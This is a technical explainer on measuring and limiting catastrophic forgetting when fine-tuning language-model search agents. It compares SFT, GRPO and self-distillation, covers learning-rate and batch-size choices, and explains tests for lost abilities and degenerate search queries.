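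They then repeated the study with real languages. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. To see whether it could still process French, they compared its internal representations of normal sentences and of the same sentences with their words shuffled. These representations became much more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

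The gap was far shorter than in the grammar experiment. When the researchers added French back to the training data, the model from step 100 recovered almost immediately. The model from step 1,000, which had seen about 33 million tokens of English, needed almost as much training as a model that had never learned French. So a lost behavior may be easy to recover early in fine-tuning but hard to recover later in the same run.

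An English–Turkish version gave similar results. The separation appeared only in some cases in Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained to use a single code formatting style. All of these experiments used SFT. The switch from Ukrainian to English under GRPO could be a similar suppression, but nobody can tell without checking whether that model still understood Ukrainian.

### Misread tasks and spurious forgetting

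Earlier research suggested that a model can fail at an old task while keeping the skill. Under the task inference hypothesis, which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024, a model first has to infer which task a prompt calls for, and fine-tuning can cause forgetting by biasing that inference towards the new task.

Suppose that before a model is trained as a search agent, it treats 95% of requests for a Python function as programming tasks and writes correct code for 80% of those. It succeeds on 76% of requests. If training makes it treat 90% of these requests as search questions, its success rate falls to 8%, even though its programming ability hasn't changed.

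Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this idea inside the model. They found the ten attention heads (parts of the network that move information between positions in the text) that mattered most for a task and added up their average outputs. The sum, called a function vector, is a list of numbers that signals which task to perform.

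Fine-tuning on other tasks lowered a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. When Jiang and colleagues subtracted the newest task's vector from the model's internal activity, the score rose from 39.5 to 49.1 with no change to the weights. In another test, adding the original HellaSwag vector raised scores by 7.3 points on average, although they reported the best result from five possible layers. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them. Their evidence supports this for the part of the score that came back, but the rest of the drop could be a real loss.

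Worked examples in the prompt helped the code-trained models that Harmon and colleagues studied, but they don't always correct a model that misreads its task. After a Llama 2 model learned a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. A developer who tests only with examples could overestimate how much the model has lost.

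Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence that a model can retain knowledge even when it fails a test of it. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about those people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

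The researchers then briefly trained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. This brief training included no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts throughout. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, in which the model still has the knowledge but can no longer apply it to the task.

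Zheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to the lowest layers. Freezing these layers raised final accuracy on questions about the original people from 11% to 44%. But when Han and colleagues froze the six lowest layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B during training on Korean, forgetting grew slightly worse and the model learned 11% less. Freezing may have helped only in the first experiment because its new questions had the same language and form as the old ones, whereas the Korean text introduced new vocabulary.

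## Testing for forgetting before and after training

A test for forgetting compares two models, so much of the work comes before training. The developer works in this order:

1. List what must survive. For the question-answering agent, the list might include writing short programs, replying politely, calling other tools, refusing harmful requests and answering in Ukrainian.
2. Test the starting model on everything in the list, and run each test twice. The second run shows how many answers change without any training.
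3. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the program that extracts the answers. Keep the raw outputs.
4. Repeat the tests at several checkpoints, including some early ones.

The starting model's scores also show how much it can lose. If it gets 26% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it is barely better than guessing, so the test can't detect much forgetting.

Sampling settings affect what a test can detect. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, which removes nearly all random variation. But if training cuts the probability of a one-token answer from 90% to 55%, the model still gives that answer and the test shows no change. Sampling several answers at a higher temperature would reveal the decline. At temperature 0, the second run in step 2 needs slightly reworded prompts, because the same prompts would give almost the same outputs.

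The prompt and the answer extractor can make a model seem to have forgotten something it can still do. This happened with the code-trained models that began writing program code in their answers. Harmon and colleagues also found that models trained on code reasoning answered multiple-choice questions with numeric options by giving the number instead of the letter beside it. An extractor that looks for a letter would mark a correct answer wrong. Developers can run each test both with a plain prompt and with worked examples. The plain prompt is closer to what users will type, and the examples may bring out abilities that the plain prompt doesn't.

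Checkpoints should be closer together early in training, because the bilingual model described earlier stopped writing French within 100 steps. A developer who uses the tests to pick a checkpoint needs a separate set of questions for the final report, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

### CapTrack: ability, default behavior and execution

A developer can use *CapTrack* to draw up the list in step 1. It sorts 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, into three groups called CAN, WILL and HOW. The last column shows how the developer might test the search agent's programming in each group.

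| Group | What it measures | Examples from CapTrack | Test for the search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well | Mathematics, factual knowledge, other languages | Show two worked examples, then ask for a function that reverses a list |
| WILL | What it does by default | Refusals, answer length, formatting | Ask for the function with no further instructions |
| HOW | How reliably it follows instructions and formats | Valid JSON, tool calls, instructions kept over several turns | Ask for the function inside a JSON field named "code" |

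If the agent passes the first test but responds to the second with a search, it can still program, but its default behavior has changed.

The paper applied these tests to seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after further training on legal or medical data mixed with general data. It reports each change relative to the starting score:

change = 100% × (after − before) / before.

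The kinds of training included SFT on instructions and responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two given responses more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. SFT caused by far the most drift.

| Training | Average change |
|---|---|
| SFT | −12.66% |
| DPO | −2.43% |
| DPO, with data size, subject mix, learning rate and batch size matched to SFT | −2.71% |
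| GRPO, three mid-sized models, legal data only | about −4% |

The matched run makes it unlikely that learning rate or data size explains the gap between SFT and DPO. But none of the models was trained on agent trajectories, and the GRPO runs used a learned reward model for legal answers rather than a check of the final result, so the ranking may not hold for a search agent.

Some of the largest changes were in default behavior. After SFT on legal data, answer length fell by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models, but by 3.4% in the Qwen models. The Llama models' scores in other languages fell by 29.4%. Tool use was mostly stable, with losses mainly in tests with several turns. GRPO damaged the Llama model's instruction following and output format more than its average suggests.

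A developer who ran only the usual benchmarks could miss forgetting. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.4% on a general knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

Some changes after training may not be losses, such as shorter answers from a search agent, and *CapTrack* leaves developers to decide which changes matter. Percentages can also mislead. A three-point fall from 80 to 77 is a change of −3.75%, which *CapTrack* classes as minor, but a three-point fall from 12 to 9 is a change of −25%, which it classes as catastrophic. Reporting the raw scores as well avoids this problem.

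### Counting lost and gained questions

Harmon and colleagues count the answers that change in each direction instead of relying on the average score. Suppose that an agent's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 70% to 68%:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Wrong before training | 70 | 230 | 300 |
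| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The agent lost 90 answers and gained 70, although its accuracy moved by only two points.

Some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Someone guessing among four options is wrong three times for every lucky hit, so if a is the accuracy, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They estimate the share of questions lost by chance as

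F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

In the example, this is 0.30/3 × 0.32 = 0.032, or 32 questions. The formula for chance gains gives the same number. Subtracting 32 from each count leaves 58 lost and 38 gained. The agent could have lost at most the share of questions it could answer without guessing before training, (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1), which is 60%, or 600 questions. By this estimate, it lost 58 of those 600, just under a tenth.

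The correction is rough, and here it may be too small. Under the same assumptions, the starting model answers 600 questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 400, getting 100 of them right. If training left those 600 answers unchanged and the model guessed afresh on the rest, about 75 answers would change from right to wrong and another 75 from wrong to right. The formula predicts only 30 each way because it applies the error rate for all questions to the guessed ones. At temperature 0 the correction can be too large, since a model that has barely changed will repeat its old guesses.

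The second run of the starting model gives a more direct estimate of this noise. If 60 questions change from right to wrong between its two runs and 60 change from wrong to right, the trained agent has lost 30 more questions than noise would explain and gained 10 more.

The fall in accuracy is also weak evidence by itself. If gains and losses were equally likely, 160 changed answers would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 6.3 in the number lost. A split of 90 to 70 is 1.6 standard deviations from even, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in nine. The subjects of the lost questions can be more informative. If 50 of the 90 are about programming, and only five of the gained ones are, the agent has probably become worse at programming.

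Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Model | Further training | Lost | Most it could lose | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | RL for reasoning | 1.3 | 79.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | More pretraining, on code | 7.6 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
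| Qwen2.5 Instruct (7B) | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 58.6 | 11.0 |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | SFT on varied reasoning | 8.4 | 62.1 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | SFT on code reasoning | 17.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | SFT on mathematics | 28.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 |

OpenThinker3's average accuracy hardly changed, but it lost about one answer in twelve. Harmon and colleagues think INTELLECT-2 stayed nearly the same as its starting model, so its figures of just over 1% give a rough idea of the noise in these tests. Larger models usually lost less.

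The two models in the table given SFT on a single subject, Nemotron Code Reasoning and OpenMath2, lost the most. They are the closest parallel here to an agent fine-tuned on one narrow task. But some of their loss may come from a change in answer format rather than forgetting. OpenMath2 lost 17.1 of a possible 30.5 points on the mathematics questions. A model trained on mathematics is unlikely to have forgotten more than half of its mathematics, so it may have stopped giving answers in the expected form.

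Category names also need checking against the tests they cover. The "Culture" category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, so the drop in its scores after instruction tuning (25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B) may not reflect a broad loss of cultural knowledge.

### Tests for search queries

To test whether training has changed the queries a search agent writes, which benchmarks of this kind don't measure, a developer can give the starting model and the trained agent the same few hundred questions and compare their queries. The first query in each attempt is the easiest to compare, because later ones depend on what earlier searches returned.

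| Test | What to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Average log probability per token under the starting model | Bland queries score well, while useful rare names score badly |
| Repeated words | Number of words divided by number of distinct words | Some repetition is harmless or even helps the search |
| Shared opening | Share of queries that begin with the same three words | Templates whose first words vary |
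| Retrieval success | Share of searches that return the evidence needed | Strange wording that the engine tolerates |
| Different engine | Retrieval success with an engine not used in training | A better engine can make up for a worse query |
| Judgement | Whether a person or model can tell what the query is looking for | What the engine will actually return |

The measures of legibility and templates used for reasoning text can supplement these tests.

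ActiveQA shows why likelihood is a poor measure of quality. Before RL, the paraphraser's questions were 50% more likely under a language model than the simplified clues, yet they produced worse answers. After RL, the stock opening "What is name" made the queries look more fluent because its words are so common, so Buck and colleagues had to remove it before scoring the queries.

Retrieval success needs a separate test because an agent can answer from memory. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained one agent with a search engine that returned random passages. The agent learned to avoid searching and retrieved none of the answers, but it still answered 24.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets.

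Accuracy can likewise hide poor retrieval in a working search agent. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared trained agents with untrained counterparts on questions whose supporting documents were known. An agent trained with Search-R1 answered 64.0% of these questions correctly but found 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for its untrained counterpart. Two of the three other training methods also lowered this share, one of them by only half a percentage point, and the third raised it from 40.0% to 49.6%.

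A search can fail because the collection lacks the evidence, even when the query is good. Zhao and colleagues found that a widely used copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once during training, probably often from memory. A developer should therefore check that the collection contains the evidence before counting a search as a failure. A common shortcut is to count a search as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the results, but the answer can also appear on irrelevant pages. For example, if the answer to a question about the Opera House is Denmark, a page can mention Denmark without having anything to do with the Opera House.

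Tests with a different engine have mostly been reassuring. Jin and colleagues trained agents with BM25, a standard keyword-matching engine, or with E5, which compares meanings, and then switched engines. These are their accuracies on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require more than one fact:

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Tested with E5 | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
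| E5 | 31.2% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The agent trained with BM25 had no advantage when tested with BM25, so there is no sign that it adapted to that engine. The gap between 28.0% and 31.2% is only four questions.

*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) reports that a query writer trained with BM25 scored higher on one dataset with two meaning-based search engines than with BM25. The higher scores don't prove that the queries are generally good, because the new engines may simply be better.

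*CuSearch* (2026) shows why it is useful to compare two models on both simulated and real search engines. Its training method beat ordinary GRPO by 11.8 points with the simulated engine used in training but by only 5.1 points with a real one, so over half of the advantage was tied to the simulator.

Judges give more consistent results when they answer one narrow question at a time, such as "Does this query ask for the architect's name?", without knowing which model wrote the text. *CapTrack* uses language models as judges in this way for 14 of its 52 measures. The changes it measured had a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points across different judges. The judges could still agree with each other and disagree with people, so a developer should also have people rate a sample.

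### Three queries for one question

Suppose the agent has to find out which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House came from. Here are three possible first queries:

- Fluent: "Who was the architect of the famous opera house"
- Keyword-like: "Sydney Opera House architect nationality"
- Degenerate: "what is name opera opera house architect architect sydney"

The word counts below are real, but the other results are invented.

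| Test | Fluent | Keyword-like | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability per word | −1.6 | −2.9 | −5.0 |
| Words per distinct word | 9/8 = 1.13 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 9/7 = 1.29 |
| Agent's queries with the same first three words | 2% | 1% | 62% |
| Finds the architect with the training engine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finds the architect with another engine | No | Yes | No |
| A reader can tell what it is looking for | Partly | Yes | Partly |

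The fluent query has the best likelihood but doesn't identify the opera house, so it fails with both engines. The only word it repeats is "the", which a developer could exclude from the count.

The degenerate query works with the training engine, so a developer who measured only retrieval success there would miss the problem. Its stock opening also raises its average log-likelihood per word. If the three opening words average −2.0 and the other six average −6.5, the whole query averages (3 × −2.0 + 6 × −6.5)/9 = −5.0, compared with −6.5 without the opening.

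The keyword-like query has only middling likelihood, but it is the only one that works with both engines. If training moved an agent from queries like this one to queries like the fluent one, its likelihood score would improve while its searches got worse. A developer should therefore check retrieval success first, then use the measures of wording to help explain any change.

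## Choosing the training method and the learning rate

The two training choices that matter most for forgetting are whether the agent learns from demonstrations (SFT) or from rewards (RL), and how far each update moves its weights. Several experiments have found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of this gap came from the learning rates and batch sizes that earlier researchers used for SFT.

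### The case for reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions, and a tool-use task in which the model reads a description of a piece of software and writes the call needed to fulfill a request. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, using the same prompts and varying settings such as the learning rate. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by the average score on six tests outside the task, covering commonsense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following, pronoun resolution and programming.

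They then compared each method's best average on the old tests at each level of new skill. As the new skill improved, this average hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. It fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with a large loss. On the other two tasks, models trained with SFT kept some of their old ability at moderate new-task scores but lost it quickly near the highest scores. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

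The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer can estimate it without testing any old ability, by sampling outputs y from the starting model for each prompt x and averaging ln π₀(y|x) − ln π(y|x). Among the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

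Two agents can have the same success rate and very different KL divergences. Suppose the search agent can open with three queries that work, and that all others fail:

| First query | Starting model | Scaled up | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House architect | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| who designed the Sydney Opera House | 0.20 | 0.264 | 0.01 |
| architect of Sydney's opera house | 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.97 |
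| Any query that fails | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL from the starting model (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 3.21 |

Both trained agents succeed 99% of the time. The first has multiplied each working query's probability by 1.32, and its divergence is

0.75 ln(1/1.32) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) = −0.21 + 0.80 = 0.60 nats.

For the second it is

0.50 ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.97) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) = 3.21 nats.

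Dropping the failing queries accounts for 0.80 nats in both cases. The rest of the second agent's total comes from having almost stopped using two queries that worked. SFT would produce this second agent if every demonstration happened to use the third wording.

Shenfeld and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect RL to behave more like the first agent. They describe RL with a 0-or-1 reward as two repeated steps. The first keeps the current model's successful outputs in the same relative proportions, and the second fits the model to them. Under certain conditions, this leads to the fully successful model nearest the starting model, as measured by KL(π‖π₀). That is the other order of the divergence, but in this example scaling up gives the smallest value in both orders.

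Real training takes small steps instead of refitting the model each time, so it won't scale the queries' probabilities exactly. In a simple softmax model, one step of plain gradient ascent changes each query's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. With a baseline of 0.75, that product is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the most common working query and 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 for the rarest. RL therefore tends to strengthen the most common working query, which still keeps the agent much closer to its starting behavior than switching to the rarest one would.

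A toy experiment tested the effect of the KL divergence separately from that of the training method. A small network labeled handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, measured on pictures of clothing. The KL divergence in the other order explained 93%, while changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

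### On-policy text

RL differs from SFT in several ways, any of which might protect old abilities. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, GRPO and a simpler one that learned only from correct answers. They also tested two off-policy methods, SFT and one that learned from wrong answers as well. The on-policy methods preserved more of the old abilities, so learning from wrong answers was not the main cause of the difference.

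Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested it on the other tasks plus mathematics and safety. The SFT examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

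| Model and task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

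A negative loss is an improvement. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare attempts with each other, learned less but also caused little forgetting in most cases.

SFT on the puzzle also damaged ordinary conversation. On a chat test that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the time before fine-tuning, 0.0% after SFT and 42.0% after RL. Joshi and colleagues later noticed that the released SFT answers to the puzzle contain no reasoning, so the model may simply have learned to reply to everything with a bare equation.

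Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between SFT and RL with one-dimensional bell curves. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which penalizes a model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes a model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. Intuitively, RL should abandon old behavior faster than SFT.

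When the model is a single bell curve, the RL objective causes slightly more forgetting than the SFT objective. The target has an old peak at −3, which holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5. The curve has to move away from the old peak to cover most of the new one, and its overlap with the old peak falls by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. SFT causes more forgetting when the model has two curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. RL moves the spare curve to the new peak and leaves the other almost unchanged, while SFT draws probability away from the old peak and reduces the overlap by 0.12. If the spare curve has to move further, RL also starts to reduce the overlap with the old peak.

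*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects that comparisons built this way vary the target as well as the objective. The SFT objective fits only data from the new peak, while the RL objective fits a mixture that still includes the old one. RL's target includes the old behavior only because of the KL penalty, so the illustration also can't explain why GRPO without the penalty usually did just as well.

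Chen and colleagues tested whether fresher training text reduces forgetting. When they ran SFT on correct answers collected once from the starting model, the model still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers at the start of every epoch (one pass through the prompts), two Qwen models matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than RL, which needs new text at every step.

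The source of the text alone doesn't easily explain why the one-time collection failed. The starting model's own correct answers have exactly the proportions of the "scaled up" agent in the example, so SFT on them should barely move the model. Yet when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge this way, it moved 39.3 nats from its starting point and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Something else in the training must have caused this, and a high learning rate is an obvious candidate.

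The same experiments weaken the case for KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. Across all of Chen and colleagues' small-model runs, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. RL on the puzzle produced a KL divergence of 70.6 nats in the small Llama model without reducing its performance on other tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that output KL does not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. It also reports that RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the task more slowly. A rising KL divergence is a useful warning within one task, but a threshold taken from one task is not a useful guide for another.

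### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL needs a reward, but a developer may have only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. It is a form of on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own outputs to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In SDFT, the teacher is a copy of the student, but it is also given a demonstration.

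1. The student answers the prompt without help.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, a demonstration and an instruction to give an answer of its own.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way towards the student's.

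The loss that the researchers used in practice is

E[Σ_t KL(π_T(·|x, c, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, y_<t))], with the output y drawn from the student π,

where π_T is the teacher, x the prompt, c the demonstration and y_<t the student's text so far. Their derivation puts the student first in the divergence, but putting the teacher first worked better.

Suppose the student begins its query with "who" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and the demonstration begins with "Sydney". SFT sets the target probability of "Sydney" to 1, so under plain gradient descent it raises the word's score by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 times the learning rate. A teacher that has read the demonstration might give "Sydney" a probability of only 0.7, which reduces the increase to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 times the learning rate. If the student has already written "who", the teacher provides target probabilities for what comes next,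 whereas SFT never trains on that beginning.

SDFT works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher, which is the model with a demonstration in its prompt, was also closer to the starting model than an SFT model was, at 0.68 nats against 1.26. On chemistry, SDFT scored four points higher than SFT with the 7B model and seven points higher with a 14B model, but it scored lower than SFT with a 3B model.

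The training method also affected the length of the model's output. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, learned from medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened the average output only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT can also introduce odd phrases. Student models sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because the teacher had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. It was also hard to get a non-reasoning model to write out its reasoning using SDFT.

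The tool-use task required matching a request to a call, not reading results and deciding what to search for next. In a full search trajectory, the student's results may differ from those in the demonstration, so the teacher's guidance could be wrong for the student's situation. SDFT is also slower than SFT because the student has to generate an answer for every training prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT, while Joshi and colleagues estimate 1.9 times for training.

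### SFT with gentler settings

For every method, Shenfeld and colleagues reported the run with the best validation score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues repeated their tool-use experiment and found that this choice had a large effect on SFT:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Average of six old tests | Instruction following | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 |
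| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 |
| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 |
| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 | 65.44 |

With the lower learning rate and smaller batch, SFT scored 1.03 points lower on the new skill, which is one question on the 97-question tool-use test, and 9.27 points higher on the old skills. A developer who picked the run with the highest tool-use score would have lost 30 points on instruction following.

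They then reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
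| Llama 1B, knowledge | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. They made SFT competitive with GRPO for the 8B model, but the 1B model still forgot less with GRPO.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and found that SFT learned too little, even with more epochs. Batch size may explain the disagreement. Two passes through 12,000 examples give about 188 updates with the batch size of 128 they used for this task, and 1,500 with a batch size of 16.

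Joshi and colleagues don't explain why many small steps do less harm, but the distances from the study of two timescales suggest a reason. At learning rate η, t steps can move a weight ηt in a consistent direction and about η√t at random. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 188 steps can move a weight 0.0094 in a consistent direction and about 0.0007 at random. At 10⁻⁵, 1,500 steps can move it 0.015 in a consistent direction but only 0.0004 at random. The run with the lower learning rate can therefore learn more while drifting less at random. This is a rough estimate, because small batches make each step noisier and the learning rate changes during a run.

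The challenge applies less directly to the 2025 comparison of SFT with RL, which compared the best runs at every level of new skill. Its SFT settings included a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. RL still did better for the 3B model, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

### Selecting a run by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing among finished runs. Both use the change in the new-task score (the gain) and the change in the average score on old abilities.

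- **Joint score:** choose the run with the highest gain plus change in old abilities.
- **Forgetting budget:** set a maximum acceptable loss, such as two points, and choose the run with the highest gain among those within it.

Here are four invented runs of the search agent:

| Learning rate | Gain in answer accuracy | Change in old abilities | Joint score | Within a 2-point budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
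| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.0 | −0.4 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +14.0 | −1.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | +17.0 | −3.5 | 13.5 | No |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | +18.0 | −11.0 | 7.0 | No |

A developer would choose the last run based on accuracy alone, the third based on the joint score, and the second based on a limit on forgetting. A limit is usually easier to defend for an agent that people will also use for other things, because the developer decides in advance how much forgetting is acceptable.

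Both rules can miss a large loss in one ability. When the average covers nine old abilities, a nine-point loss in one lowers the average by only one point. In Joshi and colleagues' results, the SDFT run favored by the joint score on chemistry had lost only 3.2 points on average, but its instruction following had fallen from 73.3% to 57.7%. A developer can add a second limit, for example that no ability on the list may fall by more than five points. RL needs this check too, since training on one domain can destroy a single ability while the average stays steady.

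With budgets in place, SFT and SDFT were close on two of three tasks. The figures are gains on the new task for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | SFT, 2-point budget | SDFT, 2-point budget | SFT, 3-point budget | SDFT, 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam questions | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

The exception is the legal questions, which SFT could not learn well without forgetting. With a slightly larger budget, SDFT learned far more. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks, although its highest rates caused severe forgetting too.

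Testing every combination of seven learning rates and three batch sizes takes 21 runs. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that needs about four:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate.
2. If old abilities fell by more than two points, try a lower rate. Otherwise try a higher one. Keep halving the remaining range.
3. Take the run with the best joint score and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. If that doesn't help, stop.

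On their finished runs, this search found the best SFT setting for chemistry and tool use and came within 2.72 points of the best joint score for the bar exam. They also found that using only three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choices as using all nine. The selected run should still be tested on all nine, because these three would not directly reveal a loss in programming or instruction following.

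Training statistics can't replace retention tests, because the size of the weight changes and the loss on the new task looked much the same in runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't. Joshi and colleagues do not report checking the KL divergence as a warning sign, which would have been a useful test of Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction.

### When a low learning rate is not enough

Other studies mostly support gentler SFT. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model's instruction-following score fell from 73.94 to 54.42 after SFT on mathematics at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but only to 68.87 at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The mathematics scores at the two rates were within a point of each other. Both runs used the same batch size, so batch size does not explain the difference in forgetting.

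In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to classify opinions. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and still correctly answered 97.0% of the old questions it had answered correctly before training. At 10⁻⁵, it lost 2.1 points on the new task and still correctly answered only 32.9% of those old questions. The best rate was the lowest they tried, a hundredth of the gentle rate in the tool-use experiment, so a developer can't copy a rate from another model or dataset.

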